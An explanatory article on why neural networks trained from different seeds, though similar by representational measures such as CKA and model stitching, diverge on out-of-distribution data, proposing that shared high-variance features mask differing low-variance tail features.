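# Why neural networks with similar internal representations can behave differently on unfamiliar data

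## Which findings seem to conflict, and what is the proposed explanation?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cow", through a stack of layers. Each layer does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the previous layer, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, example by example, until the outputs mostly match the right answers. The weights start at random values and the examples arrive in random order, so two training runs on the same data end with different weights. A single number, the seed, fixes those random choices. Researchers who want several versions of a network often change only the seed.

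Comparisons of internal activity and experiments that join half of one network to half of another often suggest that the networks are nearly the same. Yet networks with equal test scores can give quite different answers when the data change. One proposed explanation is that the networks agree on a few prominent features of the data but differ on smaller ones, which hardly matter in training but matter a good deal on unfamiliar data.

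### Cows, camels and the basic terms

A network that sorts photographs into cows and camels might be trained on data in which most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Such imbalances are common. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also uses the example of cows. If most of the cows in the training data stand on grassland, a network can find cows by detecting grass, but this fails when a cow appears on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) shows this failure in recognition software that labelled cows correctly in Alpine pastures but missed or misdescribed them beside the sea.

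A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later given. Photographs from the same source as the training set are in-distribution, while the photographs of cows on beaches are out-of-distribution. Test sets usually come from the same source as the training set, so a good test score is weak evidence of how well the model will do on the beach photographs.

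For each photograph, every unit in a layer produces a number called its activation, and the list of these activations is the layer's representation of the photograph. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write the representations of many inputs as a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. The readout is the part of the network that turns a representation into an output, either the later layers or just the final weights.

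A feature is a property of the input, such as the colour of the ground or the shape of the muzzle. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines it as the result of applying some function to the input. When we compare networks, we must also be able to read the property from the representation, usually along some direction in it.

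As an invented example, suppose the last layer before the output has only two units. One gives +10 for green ground and −10 for sand. The other gives +1 for a cow's muzzle and −1 for a camel's. Ground colour matches the correct label in 95 out of 100 photographs and the muzzle signal in 98, and the errors in the two signals are unrelated.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. With equal numbers of cows and camels, both means are zero, so the ground unit has variance 100 and the muzzle unit has variance 1. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by variance. The first is the direction along which the photographs spread out most, and the next is the direction of largest spread at right angles to it. In this toy layer, the first principal component carries more than 99% of the variance and lies about five degrees from the ground direction, tilted because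 ground and muzzle usually agree. Ground colour is therefore a dominant feature, meaning one with a large share of the variance on the training data, while the muzzle is a tail feature, meaning one with a small share.

Now suppose the readout multiplies the ground unit by 0.1 and the muzzle unit by 3, adds the results, and outputs "cow" if the sum is positive. The ground unit contributes plus or minus 1 and the muzzle unit plus or minus 3, so the muzzle unit determines the output for every photograph, and the network scores 98%.

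A second network, trained from another seed, has the same ground unit and the same readout weights, but its small unit responds to haze on the horizon. The unit outputs +1 for clear air and −1 for haze, which desert photographs tend to have. Suppose this signal also matches the label 98 times in 100, again with unrelated mistakes. Both networks then score 98%. Given a photograph of a cow on a hazy beach, the first network computes −1 + 3 = 2 and classifies it as a cow, while the second computes −1 − 3 = −4 and classifies it as a camel.

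These two networks score above 0.9999 on the training photographs under centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score that compares the pattern of pairwise similarities among inputs in two representations. The second network's readout also works on the first network's representation with no loss of accuracy. The proposed explanation is therefore at least coherent, but experiments would have to show whether real networks are built anything like this.

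### Three findings that look incompatible

Similarity scores between separately trained networks are often high, but not always. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) report in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that CKA scores between networks with different random starts vary by architecture and task and can fall to 0.

Model stitching joins the early layers of one frozen network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, through a small trained map. The stitched network often works. For networks that differed only in their random initialization, Bansal and colleagues found that stitching increased error by at most 3%.

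The remaining finding is that networks with equal in-distribution scores can behave very differently after a shift.

The three findings seem to conflict because a network computes its output only from its representation. If two networks represent a photograph the same way and their readouts are interchangeable, it seems their outputs should agree. Klabunde and colleagues state that when outputs differ, the representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) goes further. It treats representational similarity as agreement on the hardest task, reconstructing the entire input, and derives that networks similar in this sense are similar on every task that depends deterministically on the input.

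The stitching results suggest the same interpretation. Bansal and colleagues contrast a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every trained network is different inside, with an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks are roughly alike. Their experiments favour the second. The Platonic representation hypothesis similarly proposes that capable models converge towards a shared representation of the world.

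The argument assumes that the networks' representations are the same, but the experiments show only that they are similar in a particular sense and on particular inputs. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) explains that sense in terms of linear readouts. Suppose we assign target values to a set of inputs, fit the best linear readout (with a penalty on large weights) to each network's representation, and measure how well the two sets of predictions agree. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a normalised average of that agreement over all possible targets. It does not report the worst case, although the mathematics for computing it is no harder. Two networks with a high CKA score can therefore still agree poorly on a particular target, and distinguishing cows from camels on beaches might be such a target.

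Similarity scores can also miss differences between networks because researchers usually compute them on in-distribution data, which includes few or no cows on beaches. Klabunde and colleagues note that out-of-distribution inputs tend to amplify differences in the networks' outputs.

Differences in the readout, the part of a network that turns its representation into an output, may also explain the conflict. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and finds that hidden representation and overall function can vary independently, since a change in one layer can cancel a change in the next. Two networks can compute different functions even if one's representation can be predicted linearly, and very accurately, from the other's.

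So the findings do not logically contradict each other, but explaining them also requires identifying what the networks share, where they differ, and why the usual measures do not detect the difference.

### The explanation as five claims

1. A few features carry most of the variance in a representation.
2. Separately trained networks share these dominant features.
3. The same networks differ in their tail features.
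4. Similarity scores and stitching barely register the tail.
5. Tail features can decide what a network does after a distribution shift.

Parts of the proposed explanation appeared in earlier work. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) matched units across four image networks trained from different random starts, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Some units had near-perfect counterparts in another network, while the worst-matched had a correlation of only about 0.3 with their nearest equivalent. The paper concluded that networks share a core representation, but that some rare features appear in one network and not in another. *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (Jiang, Baek and Kolter, 2023) suggests that rare features cause different models to predict differently. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* reports that, when tested by stitching,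 a model that learned a spurious correlation can look fully compatible with one that learned the intended information.

Each of the five claims could be false while the others, or something close to them, are true. Evidence for one is therefore not necessarily evidence for all, though they are easy to mistake for a single claim.

Claim 1 would fail if variance were spread thinly over hundreds of features. Networks could still share most of those features and differ on the few that matter on a beach, but the contrast between large and small features would not explain the disagreement. Claim 2 would fail if each network had large features of its own, and the CKA values near 0 suggest that this may sometimes happen. Claim 3 would fail if both networks represented the muzzle and the haze signal equally well but weighted them differently in the readout. They would then disagree about the hazy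 beach even though their small features were identical.

Claim 4 depends on which similarity score is used. It could hold for CKA but not for canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older score, because CCA rescales directions so that a small one counts as much as a large one. In the framework of Harvey and colleagues, the two scores differ only in the penalty on the readout.

Claim 5 is perhaps the easiest to take for granted. The failures on beaches might come from the dominant feature, grass, while the tail contributes only noise. Claims 1 to 4 could then all be correct but irrelevant to behaviour.

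### Four things that "dominant" and "tail" can mean

The words invite a confusion that runs through much of the literature. A feature can be large or small in at least four respects:

| Respect | What one measures | In the cow and camel photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the representation | Share of the spread in activations | Ground colour is large, muzzle small |
| Frequency in the data | Share of training examples with the property | Grass is common, an ear tag rare |
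| Redundancy in the input | How many separate parts of the input carry the information | Grass fills thousands of pixels, a muzzle one patch |
| Usefulness for the task | How well the feature predicts the label | Muzzle 98%, ground 95% |

In the definitions above, "dominant" and "tail" refer only to variance. A feature is "rare" if it is present in few training examples, whatever its variance.

Lampinen and colleagues provide the clearest case of a feature that is useful despite explaining little variance. They trained a small network on strings of 32 binary digits, with one output for the value of a particular digit, which is easy, and another for whether the sum of four others is odd, which is hard. It learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later account of this experiment, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance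 in the layer just before the output, and the hard one around 5%. When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the easy answer stayed perfect but the hard answer fell to chance, where it remained until they kept at least four. Pushing the representation along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answer without changing the easy one. One of the two outputs therefore relied completely on a feature that explained only around 5% of the variance. For claim 5, it matters that each feature had its own output, whereas in ordinary classification features such as muzzle and ground compete to predict a single label.

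*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to five of 768 units dominated the standard measure of similarity between word representations in several language models. In one layer of the XLNet model, a single unit supplied more than 99% of the average similarity. These units have disproportionately high variance and track things like punctuation and a word's position in the text. Setting individual units to zero showed that the units that dominated similarity were not the ones that most affected the model's predictions.

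A rare signal can also account for most of a layer's variance if it is very large when it occurs. Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of many language models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share falls from 97% to 3% when they leave out the first position in each text. This variance is still useful, because these huge activations help steer the model's attention.

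The effect of redundancy is harder to isolate. Lampinen and colleagues trained image networks to report an object's colour, texture and shape. A single pixel reveals the colour, so colour is about as redundant as a feature can be, and it accounted for the largest share of variance in plain convolutional networks. In ResNets, which add shortcut connections between layers, shape accounted for the largest share, even though they also learned colour fastest.

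*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how well it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. A network can rely on a less predictive feature because it is more available. A feature's predictivity also depends on the data. The haze signal predicts the label 98% of the time on the training photographs but may be useless on photographs taken at the seaside.

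Jiang and colleagues call frequent features dominant and infrequent ones rare, but they select features by variance, taking the top 50 principal components of each network's last hidden layer. Even their "rare" features therefore have fairly high variance. Their suggestion about the tail supports claim 3 only to the extent that infrequent features also have low variance. That may often be true. When Lampinen and colleagues made one feature present in 50% of examples and an equally difficult one present in 10%, the less common feature accounted for less variance, although the network learned both perfectly. The first position in Llama's texts is an exception, because it is infrequent but does not have low variance.

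## How differently do models with equal test scores behave on unfamiliar data?

The classic evidence comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is small by current standards. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times, each time continuing its training on a new task called language inference. In this task, the model decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training pairs came from MNLI, a large collection of such sentences. All 100 runs began with the same BERT weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

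The copies had nearly the same accuracy on new pairs from MNLI, between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a test set designed to expose certain shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "implies" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. That gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctor". On the part of HANS where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On the pairs that swap subject and object, like this one, it ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points.

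This spread is too large to be due to luck. If every copy had the same 19% chance of getting each pair right, independently of the other pairs, the standard deviation would be 17 points only if the test had about five pairs, and HANS has far more.

The 100 copies' scores varied widely on some types of sentence in HANS but hardly at all on others. "The student was stopped by the doctor" does not imply "The student stopped the doctor", but no copy got more than 4% of such passive sentences right. Every copy scored at least 93% on the word-overlap pairs where the shortcut gives the correct answer.

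### Many solutions with one test score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on in-distribution data. The model a given run returns may then depend on the seed.

They contrast underspecification with structural failure, where a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge cancerous, so a model trained on these photographs gains accuracy by detecting ink. Every training run should learn to do this and fail in the same way when the ink is missing. In HANS, the errors on passives look more like structural failure, and those on swapped sentences look more like underspecification.

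For their vision experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all from the same weights, which had been trained on a much bigger image collection. They tested both groups on the most heavily damaged versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions.

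| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies varied in accuracy more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs. ObjectNet was also very hard for them, yet their scores differed by only a few tenths of a point. A large drop in accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the copies will differ. BiT was much more accurate throughout, but its copies varied more than the ResNet-50 copies on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet.

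The same paper also reports a medical example that is closer to deployment. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease were identical except for the random seed used in fine-tuning. They differed more from one another on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. This gap is unlikely to be due to sample size (p = 0.007).

Test-set noise accounts for some of the smaller differences in this literature. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points across runs, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was only 0.21. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so little of its variation came from test-set noise. D'Amour and colleagues compared the spread in their results with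 what they would expect if errors fell at random among the copies. The ObjectNet spread, though small, was significantly larger than that (p = 0.002), while the ImageNet spread was not (p = 0.203).

### Newer and larger models

In speech recognition, newer and larger models still have this problem. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on speech systems built on language models, which the researchers adapted with six different seeds. On familiar data, recordings from the LibriSpeech audiobook collection, the word error rate differed by 0.04 percentage points between the best and worst seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it differed by 8.57 points. Harder audio leaves more room for variation, so the researchers divided each standard deviation by the average error. This ratio was 1.1% for the easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% for the hard ones and 18.6%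 for Common Voice, which suggests that difficulty explains part of the increase and the shift to unfamiliar data explains most of it.

The same pattern appeared in a model with 8 billion parameters (weights). Results from three seeds spanned 0.06 points on familiar speech and 2.66 on Common Voice. The narrower range is only weak evidence that size helps, because three runs are less likely than six to include an extreme result.

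Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". They used 80 seeds per setting, enough to see the shape of the distribution of scores. Two rules fit all the question examples in training: move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct English, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results on sentences with a clause in the middle. Most six-layer models scored 100% on those sentences, some scored 0%, and few fell in between. Three-layer models varied less between seeds, clustering around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule consistently.

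In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, size had the opposite effect. They reset the last layers of two Qwen2.5 language models and trained them further on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it did not produce valid answers, and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored roughly 25% or better. The training loss showed no sign of the two groups. Because the training mix included such questions, this is more an example of models diverging on a particular skill than a clean test of distribution shift.

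Large divergence is still not typical. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares language models trained with three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 configurations. The median gap between the highest and lowest learning score was 0.020, though one condition in ten had a gap of at least 0.160. The models also tended to do worse on phenomena with larger gaps. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. The classifiers varied more across seeds under larger shifts, but their performance declined in much the same pattern for every seed.

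### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

The comparisons so far have mostly been between accuracies, but two models with the same accuracy can still disagree on many inputs. Suppose two models each label 80 of 100 photographs correctly. They might give the same wrong labels to the same 20 photographs and never disagree, or they might mislabel entirely different photographs and disagree on 40.

Real models fall between these extremes. On average, two of the BERT copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the MNLI pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and 526 wrong. On the remaining 28%, some copies were right and others wrong. Some later models agree less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of language model, up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds of the same size, but agreement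 on individual multiple-choice answers was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a question with four equally popular options, that means two models give the same answer about 62% of the time.

The same thing happens in fine-tuning. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model retrained with three new seeds. Two runs on the same amount of data both missed, on average, 59.8% of the items that at least one of them missed. If the two runs make equally many mistakes, about three quarters of each run's mistakes are shared.

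D'Amour and colleagues also measured how often two copies of a model label the same photograph differently. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16.0% of ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs, even though the copies had almost the same ObjectNet score, around 26%. For BiT, disagreement rose from 6.4% on ImageNet to 25.3% on ObjectNet.

Much of the rise in disagreement may come from the models making more mistakes, so it doesn't prove that unfamiliar images bring out hidden differences. On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 copies had an error rate of 24.1%, and their disagreement was about 0.66 times that rate. On ObjectNet the ratio was 0.69. The BiT ratio rose from 0.46 to 0.53. These comparisons are rough because the two test sets cover different ranges of objects. The ResNet-50 copies also shared many errors. They agreed on 49.1% of ObjectNet photographs but can have been right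 together on at most 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23%.

### Shifts on which performance is predictable

The strongest evidence against widespread divergence comes from comparing many models at once. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large image networks, on pairs of familiar and shifted test sets. They plotted one accuracy against the other on a probit scale, which stretches out values near 0% and 100%. On many shifts the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for:

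- 0.997 for a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs
- 0.996 for a newly collected version of ImageNet
- 0.990 for CIFAR-10 with artificial fog
- 0.984 for satellite images from later years.

Models were usually less accurate on unfamiliar data, but a model's accuracy on familiar data was enough to predict its accuracy on unfamiliar data. *CNS-Bench* (2025) also reports a correlation between the two accuracies when image disturbances increase gradually.

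The rule has clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, which tests tumour detection in tissue images from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95%. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove this variability, so the random seed cannot be the only cause. The line also fits poorly for CIFAR-10 images with added random noise of equal strength in every direction (R² = 0.44). For photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, Miller and colleagues found one trend for models pretrained on ImageNet (R² = 0.881) and a much looser one for models trained from scratch (R² = 0.536).

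Their mathematical model suggests why noise might break the pattern. It treats the examples of each class as a cloud of points and each classifier as a flat boundary between the clouds. On the probit scale, a classifier's accuracy is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary divided by the cloud's width in that direction. If the clouds are round and a shift brings their centres closer or widens them, this ratio is multiplied by the same number for every classifier, so the classifiers' probit-scaled accuracies before and after the shift fall on a line. The shift may also move the clouds in a random direction, but with many dimensions that direction is nearly at right angles to anything a given classifier uses.

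Real data form elongated clouds. Suppose one classifier uses a direction in which the cloud has a standard deviation of 10 and its centre is 20 from the boundary, while another uses a direction in which the standard deviation is 1 and the distance is 2. Both centres are two standard deviations from the boundary, so both classifiers score 97.7%. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 in every direction reduces the first distance to 20/√109, or 1.92, standard deviations and the second to 2/√10, or 0.63. The accuracies fall to 97.2% and 73.6%. Noise with the same elongated shape as the data would have lowered both accuracies equally, and when Miller and colleagues added noise of that kind to CIFAR-10, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This gives some support to an explanation based on low-variance features, although the variance here is in the images and not in a network's activations.

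A similar regularity holds for agreement. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer before and after a shift in the data. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Using the paper's values for fog on CIFAR-10, a network with 90% accuracy on clear images should score about 80% in fog. Two networks that agree on 90% of clear images should agree on about 81% of foggy ones, a predictable rise in disagreement from 10% to about 19%. On Camelyon17, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely, with R² values of 0.26 and 0.23 respectively.

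*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can cause models that score better on familiar data to do worse than other models on unfamiliar data.

The lines can be reconciled with the seed experiments because Miller and colleagues compared models of widely differing quality, whereas D'Amour and colleagues compared copies whose ImageNet scores were almost identical. If the accuracies of many models on pixelated images had a standard deviation of 15 points, a seed-to-seed deviation of 2.4 points would by itself lower R² only to about 0.97. Models can therefore fall very close to a line even if those with almost identical ImageNet scores differ enough on unfamiliar data to matter to someone choosing between them.

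Any explanation must account for why models diverge on some kinds of unfamiliar data but not others. 100 copies of BERT scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on swapped sentences, but all of them failed on passives, and image models that perform similarly in fog can perform very differently on data from a new hospital. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) found that similarity scores computed on familiar data predict performance on shifted data in some sets of models, but do no better than chance in another. If networks differ in their tail features, those differences must affect the output on swapped sentences and pixelated photographs, but largely cancel out or go unused on many other shifts.

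## Why do a few features take up most of a network's activity?

A feature can dominate a network's activity because the input repeats it many times, or because of the way the network learns. Simple mathematics explains much of both effects, but the best-controlled experiment shows a large imbalance that neither repetition nor variance in the input can explain.

### Repeated signals add up

In a photograph of a cow in a field, thousands of pixels are green because they all show grass. Suppose k inputs to a network carry the same signal, and each adds its own noise, unrelated to the signal and to the noise in the other inputs. If the signal has variance S and the noise in each input has variance N, then each input has variance S + N. The covariance of any two inputs (the average product of their deviations from their means) is S, because they share only the signal.

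The principal components of the inputs are the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, and the variance along each component is its eigenvalue. One eigenvector weights all k inputs equally. Multiplying the matrix by a vector of ones sums each row, which has one entry of S + N and k − 1 entries of S. Every row therefore sums to kS + N, which is the eigenvalue. In any direction at right angles to this one, the weights sum to zero, so the shared signal cancels and only the noise variance N remains.

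With S = N = 1, a single input (k = 1) has variance 2. For k = 20, the largest eigenvalue is 21 and the other 19 are 1 each. Suppose ground colour reaches the network through these 20 inputs, and muzzle shape, an unrelated signal of the same strength, reaches it through one more. The total variance is then 42. The ground direction holds 21 of this (50%) and the muzzle holds 2 (just under 5%), although neither signal is stronger in any single input. The ground signal is also cleaner, since it makes up 20 of the 21 units of variance in its direction, compared with one of the two for the muzzle.

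These are variances in the input. A wide linear layer with random weights roughly preserves their proportions, so ground colour may be a network's dominant feature before training.

Research on natural abstractions, the idea that many different learners arrive at the same high-level concepts, gives redundancy a larger role. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, describes the hypothesis that these shared concepts are functions of information that a learner can recover from many separate parts of a system. For example, any small patch of a turning gear reveals how fast the gear turns, but distant patches reveal almost nothing about the motion of a particular atom. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a related theorem in *Natural Latents*. They call a variable redundant if each part of the data is enough to determine it, as any small patch of a bike picture might reveal the bike's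 colour. If a learner's internal variables account for all the statistical dependence between the parts, they must also determine every redundant variable. When applied to two learners, the theorem assumes that both are Bayesian and make the same predictions about the data. It may not apply to a classifier trained only on labels, which need not model how its pixels depend on one another. The theorem also addresses only whether information is present, not how much variance it has. According to Erik and colleagues, the evidence from neural networks is mixed.

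### Networks learn large features first

In the simplest case, variance also determines the speed of learning. Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of uncorrelated inputs with mean zero, and the correct output is the same sum with the correct weights. The loss is half the average squared error. Because the inputs are uncorrelated, the loss splits into a separate term for each input, ½v(w* − w)², where v is the input's variance, w its current weight and w* its correct weight.

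Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of very small steps. It changes each weight at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss, which is v(w* − w). The gap between a weight and its correct value therefore closes at a speed proportional to the gap itself, which gives

gap at time t = starting gap × e^(−vt).

If two inputs have variances 1 and 0.01, then by time 10 the first input's gap has shrunk to e^(−10), or about 0.00005, of its starting size. The second input's gap is still e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, of its starting size, and doesn't reach e^(−10) until time 1,000.

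At time 10, the second weight is about 90% of its random starting value plus 10% of the correct value, so two networks with different seeds keep about 90% of their initial difference in that weight. The remaining error in that weight barely affects the loss. If both weights start 1 away from their correct values, the loss starts at 0.505 and falls by 99%, because the second input never contributes more than 0.005.

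*High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) derives the same exponential for correlated inputs, with principal components in place of single inputs. Redundancy therefore speeds up learning. In the example with twenty ground inputs, the gap in the ground direction closes at rate 21 and the muzzle gap at rate 2. The weights never change in directions where the training data do not vary. Advani and Saxe call these directions a frozen subspace.

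Random differences between two networks in the low-variance tail persist only if training stops before the weights converge, because networks trained this way on the same data eventually reach the same weight in every direction that has any variance. Noise in the training labels also causes an error in each final weight, proportional to the noise variance divided by the variance of that direction, so the directions with the least variance overfit the most.

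*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) notes that the variances of the principal components of natural images decay exponentially, so models trained to reconstruct images learn the low-variance part late. But when the researchers filtered the images, keeping the low-variance part gave higher test accuracy than keeping the high-variance part, whatever percentage they filtered out. They argue that two models can therefore reconstruct images equally well but differ greatly in how well they support recognition.

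### What changes in deep networks

In a network with more than one layer, how fast each layer learns depends on the weights in the others. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the equations for this learning process in linear networks with a hidden layer. Every input direction in the analysis has the same variance, so input variance could not cause differences in learning speed.

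The path from one input pattern to one output pattern has a weight a in the first layer and b in the second, and its strength is u = ab. If a and b start out equal and small, u grows at the rate 2u(s − u), where s measures how strongly the two patterns go together in the training data. u therefore stays small for a long time, then rises rapidly and levels off as it approaches s. Learning takes a time roughly proportional to 1/s. Starting from u = 0.001, a feature with s = 1 reaches half its final strength at about time 3.5, and one with s = 0.1 at about time 23. At time 10, the weaker feature has reached only 7% of its final strength.

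The speed of learning now depends on how strongly a feature varies together with the correct output. Variance still helps, because a larger input also has a larger covariance with the output, but a small feature that predicts the output well can be learned faster than a large one that predicts it badly.

The effect of the random starting weights also differs between one-layer and deep networks. In a one-layer network, a weight that training has barely changed may still be large. In a deep network with small starting weights, any feature not yet learned has a strength near zero, so two networks trained from different seeds may both lack a tail feature instead of having different versions of it. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network trained on the same task, but they expected the match to depend on the problem.

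### Two features learned equally well

In Lampinen and colleagues' experiment with binary digits, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. Redundancy cannot explain this imbalance, because the easy feature depended on one digit and the hard one on four. The features were also equally common.

The researchers measured a feature's share by predicting every unit's activation from the feature's value alone and calculating how much of the total variance the predictions explained. They averaged the results over ten seeds.

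Easy features take up more of a network's activity partly because the network learns them first. The network learned the easy feature almost at once, and a linear readout could recover it with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. But the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues first trained networks on the hard feature alone and added the easy one later, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. Starting with the easy feature made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

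Another partial explanation is that a hard feature can be represented in more ways. A network can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The intermediate steps produce different patterns of activity, not all of which can be predicted from the final answer, so the 5% figure understates how much of the layer's activity serves the hard feature. To correct for this, the researchers repeated the measurement using all the possible patterns of the four relevant digits, which captures any function of those digits. The gap remained large for networks that had learned both features together. For networks that had learned the hard feature first, it vanished, and in some cases the hard feature had slightly more variance.

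The order of learning may also explain why less common features had less variance. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they receive more updates in training. Some of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no property has variance 0.25 if it is present in half of the examples and 0.09 if it is present in a tenth. If a network changed its activations by the same amount for both properties, the rarer one would produce about a third as much variance.

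Easy features had a larger advantage in deeper networks, while width had little effect. In transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, features also tended to have more variance near the output if the model reported them earlier or if they had more possible values. With moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a common training method called Adam, however, the hard feature had slightly more variance. ResNets' bias towards shape over colour is another exception. All these networks were small and trained on artificial data, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to large models.

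### Variance and importance

Two features can each fully determine an output yet differ tenfold in variance, because a later layer can compensate for the size of a signal. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying all of a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 increases its variance a hundredfold but leaves the network's output the same for every input.

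In *Not all solutions are created equal*, researchers altered a network that recognised handwritten digits until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label for every training image stayed the same. Ordinary training from small weights instead led to a representation that reflected the task, but a network's function does not determine how much variance each feature has.

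Tests on language models show that the directions with the most variance can matter little to a model's predictions. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) reports that two of the 768 directions in the final layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, hold 90% of the variance. Removing all variation along these two did not worsen the model's predictions on a sample passage. Keeping only the top 32 directions, which hold 99% of the variance, raised the model's perplexity from 29.3 to 269. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next piece of text as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better.

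Quemy also pushed the representation a fixed distance in different directions. Pushes along the eight directions with the most variance changed the output about a fifth as much as random pushes, and a fiftieth as much as pushes along eight directions chosen for their effect on the output. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the high-variance directions, because a fixed distance is small compared with how much they normally vary, but the removal test does not have this problem.

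*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports similar results from GPT-2's middle layers. Keeping 256 directions preserved about 99.9% of the variance but tripled perplexity, from 47 to 145. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes in it, but also reports that sensitivity is about the same in all directions. If so, importance would be as concentrated as variance, and discarding the remaining 0.1% of the variance should have done little harm.

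Tools for finding features can also overrepresent high-variance directions. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a model in which the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on behaviour after the first position in the text. A dictionary of features trained to reconstruct the activations still used 593 entries for that direction, while a dictionary trained end to end used two.

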